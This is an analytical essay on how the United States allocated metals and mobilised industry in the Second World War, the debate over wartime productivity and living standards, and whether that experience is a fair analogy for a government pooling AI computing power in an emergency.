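Smaller targets reduced the excess of orders, but officials still needed a way to match each programme to the metal available. In 1942 they tried the Production Requirements Plan, under which every large manufacturer reported its contracts and stocks to the War Production Board, and the board decided how much material each could buy. The board took too long to process the reports. It also couldn't tell whether a manufacturer was making too much of one part, because it reviewed each plant separately rather than together with the others making parts for the same tank.

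In September the Planning Committee recommended sending metal down the chain of contracts instead, from the agency that wanted the tank to the firm that made its bolts. The same month Nelson brought in Ferdinand Eberstadt, an investment banker who had led the Munitions Board. Eberstadt turned the idea into the Controlled Materials Plan, which the board announced on 2 November. It covered steel, copper and aluminium, and worked in quarterly rounds:

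1. **Bills of materials.** Each contractor listed the metal that one unit of its product required, including the parts it bought from subcontractors.
2. **Claims.** Seven "claimant agencies" used these lists to work out how much metal their programmes needed, and sent the totals to the board. They were the War Department, the Navy, the Maritime Commission, an aircraft scheduling unit, the Lend-Lease office, the Board of Economic Warfare and the office for civilian supply.
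3. **Supply.** The board estimated what the mills would produce.
4. **Quotas.** The board's Requirements Committee gave each agency an allotment of each metal.
5. **Contractors.** Each agency cut its programmes to fit and divided its allotment among its main contractors. They kept what they needed and passed the rest to their subcontractors.
6. **Mills.** Every order for metal carried an allotment number, which worked like a ration coupon. The mills filled orders that had one and reported their shipments to the board.

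Anyone who cheated faced a $10,000 fine, a year in prison or both. Makers of goods sold to many kinds of customers, such as standard motors and valves, got their allotments directly from the board.

In the invented example, the committee might give the Army 40,000 tons of plate, the Maritime Commission 35,000 and the Navy 25,000. The mill could then fill every valid order. The Army would know before the quarter began that it had to build a third fewer tanks, so it could order a third fewer engines. A higher rating no longer entitled a programme to more of the three metals. Officials kept ratings for other goods, and the Defense Production Act of 1950 carried them over.

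The government could leave out rubber, chemicals and labour because almost every weapon, ship and factory needed at least one of the three metals. A contractor with steel for 4,000 tanks did not need engines, tracks and workers for 6,000, so an agency that cut its programme to fit its supply of metal also cut its demand for everything else. The metals also came from relatively few mills, which were much easier to watch than tens of thousands of workshops.

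The method did not address shortages of parts that were scarcer than metal. A refinery might have all its steel and still wait months for a heat exchanger, as earlier programmes had waited for machine tools. Kuznets therefore argued that the board needed to schedule production as well as divide materials.

The next table covers the fourth quarter of 1943, from the board's reports as Landon-Lane and Rockoff reproduce them. Steel is in millions of short tons, and copper and aluminium are in millions of pounds.

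| | Agencies' claims | Expected supply | Allotted to agencies | Passed on to main contractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon steel | 19.6 | 15.4 | 16.7 | 15.9 |
| Copper | 450 | 345 | 364 | 331 |
| Aluminium | 803 | 782 | 728 | 686 |

The agencies asked for 27 per cent more carbon steel than the mills were likely to produce, partly because they expected the board to cut their requests. The board allotted slightly more steel than it expected to have, apparently to keep the mills working at full capacity. Yet the agencies did not pass on everything they received. Landon-Lane and Rockoff think that people would have been more careful with their allotments if the metals had still been very scarce.

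### From one agency to the next

Roosevelt had gone through several agencies by the time the plan began.

| Agency | Created | Led by | Role and limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| War Resources Board | August 1939 | Edward Stettinius | Reviewed the Army's plans; Roosevelt dissolved it in November |
| National Defense Advisory Commission | May 1940 | No chairman | Seven advisers from different interests |
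| Office of Production Management | January 1941 | William Knudsen, with the union leader Sidney Hillman | Placed priorities, but could not force firms to convert |
| Supply Priorities and Allocations Board | August 1941 | Donald Nelson, as executive director | Set policy on priorities; losers appealed to Roosevelt |
| War Production Board | January 1942 | Donald Nelson | Had wide powers on paper; left buying to the services |
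| Office of Economic Stabilization | October 1942 | James Byrnes | Controlled prices and wages, and settled disputes over them |
| Office of War Mobilization | May 1943 | James Byrnes | Settled disputes among all the war agencies |

Roosevelt did not want to give one person that much power, and the results could be absurd. In late 1941 Knudsen and Nelson were each other's superiors, because Knudsen sat on the board whose decisions Nelson carried out, and Nelson gave orders to Knudsen's office.

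The War Production Board had 18,000 employees within six months. But in March and April 1942 Nelson agreed that the Army and Navy would go on placing their own contracts, which left the board in control of materials but not of orders. A Senate committee under Harry Truman later said that Nelson could have avoided many of his troubles by taking over military buying. Gropman doubts this because the services had bought their own weapons for generations and would have fought the change, and because the board had nobody trained to do the work.

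Nelson and the military also fought over civilian goods. Somervell opposed making spare parts even for coal-mining machinery, and the Army wanted newspapers to stop printing comic strips to save paper. Nelson argued that a war economy still needed tractors, coal and workers who could get to the factory.

The board was divided as well. Nelson put Charles E. Wilson, the president of General Electric, in charge of production scheduling. This was not the C. E. Wilson of General Motors who had debated Reuther. Scheduling overlapped with Eberstadt's control of materials, and Time's *business struggle for power* reported that a shortage of parts for escort ships, aviation fuel and rubber brought the two into open conflict. In February 1943 the military wanted the board abolished. *Fight for Control of U.S. Production* quoted Nelson as saying, "I am fighting for my life." Roosevelt decided to replace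 him with Bernard Baruch, but Nelson heard about it and dismissed Eberstadt first, before Eberstadt's plan had taken effect. Roosevelt kept Nelson because he didn't want to side publicly with the military.

Byrnes succeeded where Nelson had failed, largely because he had Roosevelt's backing. He had resigned from the Supreme Court to take the stabilisation job, and he worked in the White House. Roosevelt told him, "Your decision is my decision". The Office of War Mobilization gave him the same authority over the whole war effort. Roosevelt had created the first of these agencies nearly four years earlier, and Gropman treats the delay as evidence of how inefficient the mobilisation was.

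### How much credit planning deserves

For decades most historians credited the Controlled Materials Plan with the success of American war production. The journalist Eliot Janeway argued this in 1951, pointing out that munitions output nearly doubled from 1942, before the plan, to 1943, when it was in use.

Landon-Lane and Rockoff checked this with monthly figures and found no acceleration in output that the plan could explain. The plan began as a trial in April 1943 and became compulsory in July, when munitions output was already at 86 per cent of its wartime peak. Output growth had sped up in January 1942, just after Pearl Harbor, and output fell after December 1943. Copper output peaked in June 1943 and aluminium in October because orders were falling, not because the mills had reached capacity. In the plan's first two quarters, the office that divided some kinds of aluminium among aircraft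 makers seems to have got round the controls by overstating its needs, and aircraft output still rose.

The paper also describes the plan as a retreat from central control. The plan covered fewer materials than the Production Requirements Plan and left more decisions to the services and their contractors. Rockoff praised it in a 1984 book, which the paper lists among the mistaken accounts.

Landon-Lane and Rockoff suggest that the delay in 1942 was just the time it took to build factories, and they compare the mobilisation to a gold rush. The government paid well for munitions, and firms and workers rushed to supply them. After-tax corporate profits, adjusted for inflation, rose from $6.1 billion in 1939 to $9.0 billion in 1942. Outsiders such as Henry Kaiser moved into new industries. When Du Pont began building a powder plant in southern Indiana, job-seekers increased one town's population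 from 800 to 15,000.

Their evidence is strong against Janeway's claim, because a plan can't explain growth that mostly came before it, but much weaker against government direction in general. The gold rush of 1942 depended on the government, which was the main buyer, paid for most of the new factories and often covered its suppliers' costs. Profit alone had not persuaded the car makers to convert, and they kept building cars until the government stopped them.

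The cut in the 1943 targets may also explain part of what Landon-Lane and Rockoff found. It removed about $12 billion of munitions and construction from the military's demands several months before the Controlled Materials Plan began, which probably helped make metal easier to get by the summer of 1943. If so, some of the improvement that historians later credited to the plan came from the feasibility dispute.

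The plan may still have improved the mix of weapons. The historian Alan Milward thought that without it there would not have been enough steel for landing craft. An index of total munitions can't show whether the mix improved, because a million dollars' worth of landing craft adds as much to it as a million dollars' worth of tanks that the Army no longer needed.

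## Where the extra output came from, and what happened to productivity

Most of the resources for the weapons of 1943 came from extra output, and the rest came from goods that civilians would otherwise have had. Most of the extra output came from extra work. Economists still disagree about whether the work also became more productive, and about how meaningful the official output figures are in wartime.

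### Arms beside civilian goods

Civilians use whatever output the military does not take. Suppose output rises from 100 to 180 while the military share rises from 2 to 45 per cent. Military use goes from 2 to 81, and civilian use from 98 to 99. Civilians as a group lose nothing, even though nearly half of output now goes to war, because the 80 extra units cover the military's increase of 79.

The official figures give a similar picture. *Wartime Prosperity?* (Higgs, 1992) collects the government's estimates of real GNP, which statisticians revised sharply upwards between 1975 and 1990. The table combines them with a military share of about 2 per cent in 1939 and Harrison's 42 per cent for 1944. The table is rough because the shares and the output figures come from different sets of accounts.

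| Total output in 1939 = 100 | 1939 | 1944, 1975 estimate | 1944, 1990 estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total output | 100 | 172 | 193 |
| Military use | 2 | 72 | 81 |
| Civilian use | 98 | 100 | 112 |

Higgs also measured civilian output directly, by taking all military spending out of an estimate by Simon Kuznets. On that measure, civilian output was 5 per cent higher in 1944 than in 1939, which lies between the two answers in the table.

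But starting the comparison in 1939 hides a wartime fall in civilian output. On the same measure, it grew by 19 per cent between 1939 and 1941 as the economy recovered, then fell by 14 per cent in the next two years. Most of the fall was in investment. Real private investment fell by 64 per cent between 1941 and 1943, while consumer spending, on official figures, rose by about 4 per cent between 1941 and 1944. Builders started 619,500 homes in 1941 and 138,700 in 1944. Americans ate, dressed and went to the cinema much as before, but they replaced far fewer houses, cars and shops.

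### Workers, hours and plant

Between 1940 and 1944 the armed forces grew by 10.9 million people, while the civilian labour force stayed between 54 and 56 million. About 10 million people must therefore have joined the labour force. Perhaps two million would have joined anyway as the population grew. The rest were mostly women, teenagers who left school and older people who came out of retirement. Official unemployment also fell by 7.5 million. (On Darby's count, which leaves out people on work relief, it fell by 4.6 million.) Altogether some 17 million more people were at work or in uniform, an increase of about 36 per cent.

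They also worked longer. The average week in manufacturing rose 19 per cent, from 38.1 hours to 45.2, and hours rose in most other industries too. The next table uses an assumed rise of 10 per cent across the whole economy and counts each extra person as one average worker. Because people and hours are multiplied together, it divides the growth using logarithms, and rounds to the nearest 5 per cent.

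| Source of the growth in output, 1940–44 | 1975 estimate (output up 59%) | 1990 estimate (output up 79%) |
|---|---|---|
| People who had been unemployed | 30% | 25% |
| People new to the labour force | 40% | 30% |
| Longer hours | 20% | 15% |
| Everything else, including new plant and better methods | 10% | 30% |

Both columns count the same workers and differ only in the value statisticians put on their output. The revision more than doubles the share left over for new plant and productivity, from about 13 to 31 per cent before rounding. This is probably due in part to a price index for defence goods that the government began to develop in the late 1970s and extended back to the war. The index shows munitions prices falling, so the same spending bought more weapons. If hours across the economy rose by only 5 per cent, less than assumed here, the last row would gain about 10 percentage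 points in either column.

New plant accounts for some of the last row. Field estimates that government-owned plant was equal to 8 per cent of the private manufacturing capital stock in 1941 and 50 per cent in 1944. If the private stock had stayed the same, manufacturers would have had 39 per cent more capital in 1944 than in 1941. With the usual weight of 0.3 for capital, that would raise manufacturing output by about 10 per cent. If manufacturing was a third of the economy, total output would rise by about 3 per cent. Some of the gain reduced future output. Higgs argues in FEE's *Private Capital Consumption* (2010) that private firms were running down their own capital during the war.

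Higgs's breakdown of the labour force gives another view of where the war workers came from. It counts soldiers, civilians employed by the military and workers in defence industries. Applied to a total labour force of about 56 million in 1940 and 66 million in 1944, it gives:

| Change between fiscal 1940 and fiscal 1944 | Millions of people |
|---|---|
| Rise in defence employment, including the armed forces | 26 |
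| Matched by: fall in unemployment | 8 |
| Matched by: growth of the labour force | 10 |
| Matched by: fall in other employment | 8 |

These are net figures, so an unemployed man may have taken a civilian job whose previous holder had left for war work. But the fall in unemployment covered less than a third of the war's demand for labour. Civilian industries lost about a sixth of their workers, yet their output was only about 3 per cent lower in 1944 than in 1940. Longer hours explain part of the difference. The rest suggests that the remaining workers in shops, railways and power stations were producing more per hour, unless the official price data overstate civilian output.

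### Where slack ran out first

Some industries had no slack left long before Pearl Harbor. In *The End of the Great Depression 1939-41*, Gordon and Krenn (2014) built quarterly output figures for the whole economy and compared them with potential output, meaning what the economy could produce in normal peacetime conditions. They estimated potential output by assuming steady growth between years such as 1928 and 1950. In the second quarter of 1940, output was about 18 per cent below potential. The gap had narrowed to 3 per cent by the third quarter of 1941 and closed by the fourth.

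Machine tool builders were the first to run out of spare capacity. In April 1940 Fortune magazine described them as so overwhelmed that new customers hardly dared to approach them, and by January 1941 their factories were working around the clock. One firm in Springfield, Vermont, which made about 5 per cent of the country's machine tools, raised its quoted delivery time from six months to eight, then to a year. Buyers from American and foreign companies filled the town's two hotels.

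Steel mills then neared full capacity, using 82 per cent of it in 1940, 97 per cent in 1941 and between 95 and 98 per cent over the next three years. By May 1941 aluminium was so short that makers of kettles, zips and outboard motors could get only what the aircraft plants left. Spending on consumer durables fell in the second half of 1941, despite strong demand, because officials were already cutting car production.

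Unemployment still averaged 9.9 per cent in 1941 on the official count and 6.0 per cent on Darby's. According to the Cato Institute, the number of unemployed had fallen from 7.7 million to 3.4 million by Pearl Harbor. Gordon and Krenn conclude that there were too many workers for the jobs available, while a growing number of factories had more orders than they could fill. Prices rose by 9.3 per cent over the year to the end of 1941, which would be odd if there had been slack everywhere.

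They also estimated the fiscal multiplier, the amount by which total output rises for each extra dollar of government spending. It was about 2.5 up to the middle of 1941, so private spending was growing too. It fell sharply when they included the second half of the year, because by then extra arms were displacing other goods. The figure is uncertain because it depends on a few quarters, and the preferred estimate in an earlier version of the paper, Gordon and Krenn (2010), was 1.8. The change in mid-1941 is better supported, since the steel, car and price figures all point to it.

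Field warns against concluding that the country was nearly mobilised by then. Barely 5 per cent of the real defence spending of 1940 to 1945 had taken place by Pearl Harbor, and factories had finished only one in twelve of the wartime aircraft. At the end of 1941 the economy had almost no slack left and was working at about its peacetime capacity, but most of what it made was still for civilians and most of its latent capacity was untouched.

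### Field's case that productivity fell

Weapons became much cheaper to build as factories repeated them, so most historians assumed that the war had made American industry more productive. Field finds the opposite for total factor productivity, which he calculates like this:

growth in productivity = growth in output − 0.7 × growth in labour − 0.3 × growth in capital

Field (2018), in *World War II and the Growth of U.S. Potential Output*, first made the calculation for manufacturing with privately owned capital only. He later added the plants that the government owned. Growth rates are in per cent a year:

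| Manufacturing | 1929–41 | 1941–48, private capital only | 1941–48, with government plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 4.43 | 1.98 | 1.98 |
| Labour | 1.22 | 1.94 | 1.94 |
| Capital | 1.11 | 3.90 | 6.75 |
| Total factor productivity | 3.25 | −0.55 | −1.40 |

Field (2023), in *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948*, estimates that manufacturing productivity fell by 1.4 per cent a year over those seven years, which left it about 9 per cent lower in 1948 than in 1941. He gives steeper declines of 3.7 per cent a year for 1941 to 1944 and 5.1 per cent a year for 1941 to 1945. He trusts the seven-year figure most because production was mainly civilian in both 1941 and 1948, whereas about 40 per cent of manufacturing output in 1944 was munitions, which had no market price.

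Much of the fall in productivity between 1941 and 1948 comes from counting the war plants as capital. A bomber factory that stood half empty in 1948 still adds to capital, so productivity falls even if nobody has become worse at making anything. Field can reasonably count it, since the country paid for it, but the figure then partly measures waste. Output per hour, which does not depend on how capital is counted, grew by only 0.04 per cent a year over the same period, after growing by more than 3 per cent a year in the 1930s.

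Productivity could fall even as each weapon became cheaper to make, because switching to weapons made factories less productive at first, and practice might not make up the whole loss. In a hypothetical factory, workers make $100 worth of cars an hour. When it switches to tanks, they make only $60 worth at first and $90 worth after a year of practice. Productivity on the tank line has risen 50 per cent, but the factory is still 10 per cent less productive than when it made cars. When the war ends, it has to change again. The economist Hugh Rockoff gives a peacetime example of how changing products can reduce output. Ford made about 1.55 million cars in 1926 but only 400,000 in 1927, when it was changing from the Model T to the Model A.

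On Field's account, productivity fell across manufacturing in 1942. In his description of the following years, reproduced on the Conversable Economist blog, it recovered a little in 1943 as workers learned their jobs, but by less than it had lost. It fell again in 1944 with a second round of new products, and demobilisation caused further disruption in 1945. Firms also hoarded materials because they did not expect to get more, and production stopped and started as parts ran out. The loss of natural rubber and the U-boat attacks on oil tankers made the shortages worse.

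Finally, Field argues that most of what people learned was of little use after the war. They learned a lot about making particular aircraft, but most of those models had gone out of production by 1945. They learned a moderate amount about making aircraft in large numbers, but the country never again needed so many so quickly. Field finds almost no sign of learning that would help any manufacturer. Ships, aircraft and other transport equipment apart from cars rose from 2.2 per cent of manufacturing output in 1941 to 20.7 per cent in 1944, then fell to 2.7 per cent in 1948.

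Wartime inventions often suited wartime shortages. Builders who could not get structural steel held up factory roofs with kiln-dried timber frames called thunderbirds, and had little reason to use them once steel was plentiful. Manufacturers scrapped most of their single-purpose machine tools, and the government's stock of surplus property reached $14.4 billion in mid-1946. The war also held back useful investment. Roads, bridges, water systems and similar public works grew by 4.17 per cent a year from 1929 to 1941 but by only 0.15 per cent a year from 1941 to 1948.

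This does not contradict Ilzetzki's finding that aircraft plants became more productive when orders rose. Like the engineer on the tank line, he followed production lines that were already running, whereas Field's figures include what industry lost by switching.

### Gordon's case for the war

Robert Gordon, co-author of the study of 1940 and 1941, argues in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016) that the war helped to make American industry permanently more productive. In his account, as summarised in Modica's *Productivity and progress* (2017), productivity growth sped up in the 1930s and peaked in the 1940s. Scarce labour and materials forced firms to find better methods, and the government gave them new factories. Gordon estimates that total factor productivity grew by nearly 3.5 per cent a year between 1940 and 1950, far faster than in other decades, according to Xconomy's *How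 a War on Climate Change Could Restore Economic Growth in America* (2016).

Gordon argues that the gains lasted because "people do not forget". He generalises from the Liberty ships to all manufacturing, arguing that almost every manufacturer had made military equipment or parts for it and applied the lessons to peacetime orders. According to Nintil's *Was World War II good for growth*, he acknowledges one cost, the private investment that the war prevented.

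Gordon and Field are partly measuring different things. Gordon's 3.5 per cent covers the whole economy from 1940, while Field's −1.4 per cent covers manufacturing from 1941. For private business outside farming, Field also finds a gain, of 1.29 per cent a year between 1941 and 1948. It came mainly from shops, wholesalers, railways and utilities, which the war had left short of capital.

Gordon's result depends heavily on his starting year. Output was still far below potential in the spring of 1940, according to his own figures with Krenn. A half-used factory still has to keep its foremen and heat its buildings, so its measured productivity improves when orders return, even if nobody learns to work more efficiently. Most of that recovery happened before Pearl Harbor, but a calculation that starts in 1940 includes it in the gains of the war decade.

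Field seems to have the stronger case on manufacturing, where learning from war production ought to appear first. Total factor productivity there grew again after 1949, but at 1.49 per cent a year until 1973, less than half the rate of the 1930s. Gordon's supporters could still say that it would have grown more slowly without the war, and no data can rule that out. In *The Great Depression's Hidden Economic Miracle* (2026), Field again argues that the great advance came in the 1930s and left potential output far higher by 1941.

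### The symposium of 2025

In 2025 the journal *Social Science History* published a symposium on Field's book, with his reply. The participants accepted much of his argument but questioned his measurements and what the argument implied. According to the symposium's introduction, *Economics of the Second World War*, the American fall in productivity was probably not an anomaly, although researchers have yet to test this on most other countries.

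**The quality of labour.** In *Commentary on The Economic Consequences of U.S. Mobilization* (2025), Peter Meyer, an economist at the Bureau of Labor Statistics, raised the common argument that new workers had less skill and experience than the men they replaced. If so, labour input grew by less than hours worked, and productivity fell by less than Field says. Field replied that employers valued women for electronics and small assembly work, and that the change of products had made much of the men's experience irrelevant. Few women kept these jobs, so the objection applies more to 1944 than to 1948.

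Meyer also pointed out that a machine's value differs from the service it provides in a year. Field agreed but thought that correcting for this would strengthen his argument, because the wartime capital stock was newer and included more short-lived equipment, which provides more service per dollar each year.

**The price of munitions.** Field converts the value of output into quantities using consumer price indexes, which don't cover weapons such as bombers. The alternatives are not obviously better. The Commerce Department's wartime statisticians assumed that munitions prices were flat. More than half of the Federal Reserve's index of industrial production in 1944 came from hours worked multiplied by assumed gains in productivity, so the index can't serve as evidence of those gains. It is also unclear how to compare one weapon with another. A B-29 bomber cost about three times as much as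 a B-24. If it was worth three B-24s, the price of heavy bombers had not risen. If it was worth two, the price had risen by half, and a dollar spent on B-29s bought a third less than a dollar spent on B-24s.

Rockoff (2025), in *Reflections on Alexander Field's The Economic Consequences of U.S. Mobilization*, accepts that few wartime production methods were useful after the war, but thinks that wartime success may have made engineers bolder and managers more willing to pay for research. His father, a rubber chemist who advised the War Production Board, filed an average of 0.5 successful patent applications a year from 1942 to 1945 and 1.8 a year from 1946 to 1960. Rockoff admits that the growth of his father's company was probably the main cause of the increase. Field replied that overconfidence after 1945 may also have contributed to the Bay of Pigs invasion and the Vietnam War.

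As a fallback, Field argues that his conclusion about the long run doesn't depend on a fall in wartime productivity. Even if factories became more efficient during the war, they soon stopped making the products they had learned to make. That seems right, so the measurement problems matter less than the argument over them suggests.

### Higgs on prices and living standards

Robert Higgs disputes the output figures. He argues that combining tanks and bread in one total requires prices that reflect what people would choose to pay, but from 1942 the government set prices, rationed goods and banned the production of many others. He also argues that weapons are at best a means of protecting the economy, like maintenance, and do not belong in a measure of what it produces for people. Kuznets had shared this concern, but decided that in a struggle for survival, winning was an end in itself.

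Estimates of wartime growth depend heavily on how war spending is treated. With 1939 output set at 100, output in 1944 was 193 by the government's 1990 estimate and 105 with all military spending removed. Kuznets's revised estimate, which allowed for overpriced munitions and left out soldiers' pay and food, was 136. Between 1945 and 1946 the official estimate falls by 19 per cent, enough to suggest a depression, while the measure without military spending rises by 27 per cent.

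Official price indexes missed black markets, falling quality and goods that had vanished from the shops, so they understated inflation and overstated what people could buy. Higgs instead uses a price index by Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz, and finds that consumption per person was 6 per cent lower in 1943 than in 1941 and did not regain the 1941 level until 1946. He adds that people were working longer hours, that factory injuries per hour rose by more than 30 per cent between 1940 and 1943, and that many workers had moved to crowded towns to find jobs.

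He also gives little weight to the end of unemployment, because any theory of the economy would predict it after so many people entered the armed forces. The government conscripted 10 million of the 16 million people who served, and the armed forces grew by 146 people for every 100 fewer unemployed.

Geloso and Pender (2023), in *The myth of wartime prosperity*, tested the argument on Canada with a new price index that accounts for wartime controls, and sided with Higgs. Geloso contributed *Understating the economic consequences of wartime mobilization* to the 2025 symposium, and he and Meyer both argued that GDP growth is a weaker guide to welfare in wartime.

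Rockoff replies that consumption held up surprisingly well. In the standard series, it dipped in 1942, then rose every year, and stayed above its 1940 level throughout the war. He agrees that the prices are doubtful, but popular histories describe Americans buying books and filling cinemas, nightclubs and Broadway theatres.

Part of the disagreement is about whom to count. Higgs divides consumer spending by the whole population, including soldiers, whose food and clothing the government bought separately. If people in uniform bought nothing themselves, spending per civilian was about the same in 1944 as in 1941, even at Higgs's prices. Higgs anticipated this point and found it unsettling, because it would mean that civilians kept up their living standards while millions of conscripts went without. Civilians probably lived a little worse than in 1941, because they worked longer hours and goods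 were poorer, but better than for most of the 1930s, as Higgs himself thinks likely.

His objection does much less to weaken the claim that the country made an extraordinary quantity of arms, since he agrees that the output was enough to overwhelm the enemy. It also doesn't affect the decomposition by people, which is a headcount. It applies most to the leftover share that might be productivity, because that share depends entirely on how statisticians priced weapons.

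### The areas that got the plants

A war plant could have changed its district by bringing in workers, suppliers and power lines that stayed, even if it did little for national productivity. Jaworski and Yang (2025), in *Did War Mobilization Cause Aggregate and Regional Growth?*, estimated the long-run effects with a model of trade and movement between regions, in which mobilisation could raise local productivity. They found that the gain in national welfare was probably modest at most, and that the effects varied by region.

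A model of this kind is needed because comparing places directly can mislead. If a plant draws its workers from a neighboring county, its own county grows and the neighbor shrinks, so a comparison of the two will show a large effect even when the country has gained nothing. The modest national result fits Field's account better than Gordon's, though some districts may still have gained a good deal.

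## AI computing power and the wartime analogy

In 1939 the United States was making far fewer weapons than it could have. Some writers on artificial intelligence think countries today are in a similar position with compute, the processing power that companies use to train and run AI models. Most of it comes from specialised chips in data centres. These writers argue that in an emergency a government could take chips that now serve programmers, shoppers and advertisers, use them for a national purpose, and have many more built.

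Analysts measure compute in H100-equivalents. One unit is the computing power of an H100, an AI chip that the American firm Nvidia released in 2022. Companies use some of their chips to train new models, which takes months of continuous work for the largest ones, and the rest for inference, which means running finished models for users.

People who cite the war often mean either the Manhattan Project, in which the government gathered scientists and money to build the atomic bomb, or the mobilisation of the whole economy. *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) puts the Manhattan Project's peak cost at 0.4 per cent of GDP, about a hundredth of the share spent on defence in 1944. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most mental work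 as well as people. Such a programme would need a lot of chips, but not an economy run like that of 1943.

### Aschenbrenner's argument

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI and was starting an investment firm, used the broader wartime analogy in 2024. On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, in the episode *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, he said that the American military was in shambles before 1939, but that the country had enough latent capacity to recover once it "got its act together". German leaders knew that they could not outproduce the United States in a long war, so they gambled on a short one.

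Aschenbrenner worried that China now has the advantage the United States had then. He said China builds something like 200 times as many ships as the United States, and had added as much electric power in a decade as the whole American grid. The United States might win a short war over Taiwan with the weapons it has, but China could probably mobilise more industry in a long one.

He thought the same applied to AI, because building a new model had become an industrial process. He expected the largest training cluster to need about 1 gigawatt of power and a million H100-equivalents in 2026, 10 gigawatts in 2028, and 100 gigawatts in 2030, more than a fifth of American electricity production. If the winner is whoever can build ten times as much, a country that is behind in chips today could still win. He extended the argument to robot factories, which he expected to follow.

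Some of his history is wrong. He said that all the European countries had spent more than 10 per cent of GDP on defence in peacetime, but on Harrison's figures Britain spent 7 per cent of its national income on defence in 1938. He also said that America was making no planes before 1939, but its factories already had French and British orders by then. These errors don't affect his argument much, since the American army was weak and the country's industrial base was enormous.

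A bigger difficulty is that China has not outbuilt the United States in compute since 2024. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reported that Epoch AI had counted more than 60 very large AI data centres running or under construction in July 2026. Only three of the largest 60 were in China. Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's biggest, has roughly 7 per cent of the compute of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest, according to Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*. They expect it to stay far behind until at least 2028.

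The reason is that American export controls restrict China's access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them, although China has plenty of electricity, as Aschenbrenner said. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimated that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, would produce about a twenty-fifth as much compute as Nvidia. Smuggling makes up some of the difference. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China through 2025, about a third of all the compute there, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

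Aschenbrenner's evidence about ships and power stations was a poor guide to chips, at least over two and a half years. Latent capacity is specific to a product. The United States had the largest industrial economy in the world in 1942 but could make hardly any rubber. Aschenbrenner could fairly answer that his argument was about a long contest, and that China had not yet made an all-out effort. Nobody knows what such an effort would produce. Somala and Bye expect Huawei to improve substantially by 2030 but not to catch up with Nvidia.

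### Epoch's national project

Epoch AI is a research group that tracks the inputs to AI. In July 2025, its analysts Berg and Ho asked how large a training run the United States could manage by the end of 2027 if the government pooled private compute and spent the same share of GDP as it did on the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme. They assumed money and political support would be available, and looked for physical limits.

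They worked it out in two ways. One started from money. Apollo's peak share, 0.8 per cent of GDP, is now about $244 billion a year. They assumed three years of spending at that rate, with a fifth of the money going on things other than hardware. Each dollar would buy 22 billion operations per second at first, and 30 per cent more each year. The run would last 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, the chips would reach 40 per cent of their theoretical speed, and simpler arithmetic would double the count:

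0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × $244 billion × 2.2 × 10¹⁰ × 8.64 million × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations

The other calculation started from Nvidia's sales. Berg and Ho valued the AI hardware already in the United States at $99 billion and projected purchases of about $230 billion a year. That came to about 27 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027, enough for about 3 × 10²⁹ operations in 100 days. Their main figure, 2 × 10²⁹, lies between the two estimates. It is about 500 times the computation used to train the largest model of the time and 10,000 times that used to train GPT-4, the OpenAI model of 2023.

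Training runs had been growing about fourfold a year, and on that trend Epoch had expected runs of this size only around 2030, so the project would gain about two years. Roughly half of that gain would come from pooling everyone's chips. The largest developer had between a fifth and a quarter of the compute, so putting it all under one organisation would make the biggest run four or five times larger, about a year's growth. The rest would come from putting a bigger share of the pooled chips into one run than companies do.

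Hardly any of the gain comes from extra money, because Epoch expected American customers to spend the $230 billion a year on chips anyway.

Berg and Ho gave several reasons for doubt. A war over Taiwan might prompt such a project but also stop Nvidia from supplying the chips. Developers usually work up to a very large run through a series of smaller ones, and spending more money can't speed these up. Extra demand could push up prices, and the government might never attempt the project.

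Their electricity estimate also looks low.

They estimate that the project would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. This estimate assumes that chips draw only 40 per cent of their full power because they reach only 40 per cent of their theoretical speed, but a chip waiting for data still uses a good deal of electricity. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported that the 15 million H100-equivalents in the world in January needed more than 10 gigawatts. At that rate, 27 million would need 18 gigawatts. Newer chips are more efficient, so the project would probably need between 10 and 18 gigawatts.

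### Four premises

For the wartime analogy to work for compute, four things have to be true:

- The country has a large stock of compute.
- It can redirect the stock quickly.
- It can add to the stock quickly.
- The emergency lasts long enough for this to matter.

### The size of the stock

The United States has a large stock of AI computing power. Stanford HAI (2026), the university institute that publishes the yearly AI Index, put the world total at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, growing 3.3-fold a year. At that pace it would have reached about 34 million by July 2026. Liang's figures imply a higher total of about 44 million, since the largest data centres had about 12 million H100-equivalents, or 27 per cent of the world's compute.

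About three quarters of the world's AI computing power is American and about a tenth is Chinese, according to Epoch estimates summarised in The Ghana Report's *Forget GDP. Meet GDI*. The Chinese share fits the smuggling estimate. If 660,000 smuggled chips were a third of China's computing power, China had about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or 12 per cent of Stanford's estimate of the world total.

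Three quarters of 34 to 44 million is 26 to 33 million, so by last summer the United States may already have had the 27 million that Berg and Ho expected for the end of 2027. This comparison overstates the growth somewhat, because they counted only Nvidia chips, which make up a little over 60 per cent of the total. Counting only Nvidia chips, the country would reach 27 million around the end of 2026, a year earlier than they expected. A national project that started now would therefore gain less from buying chips than the 2025 estimate suggested, and would depend almost entirely on pooling them.

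Few companies would have to agree to that. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent early in 2024, according to Epoch AI.

### Redirecting it

Compute is much easier to redirect than a car factory. Ford and Chrysler needed years to reach full output of bombers and tanks, whereas a data centre operator can stop one program and start another on the same machines. Aschenbrenner pointed out that reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and developers reward its successes, looks a lot like inference, so chips bought to serve customers can also help to train models.

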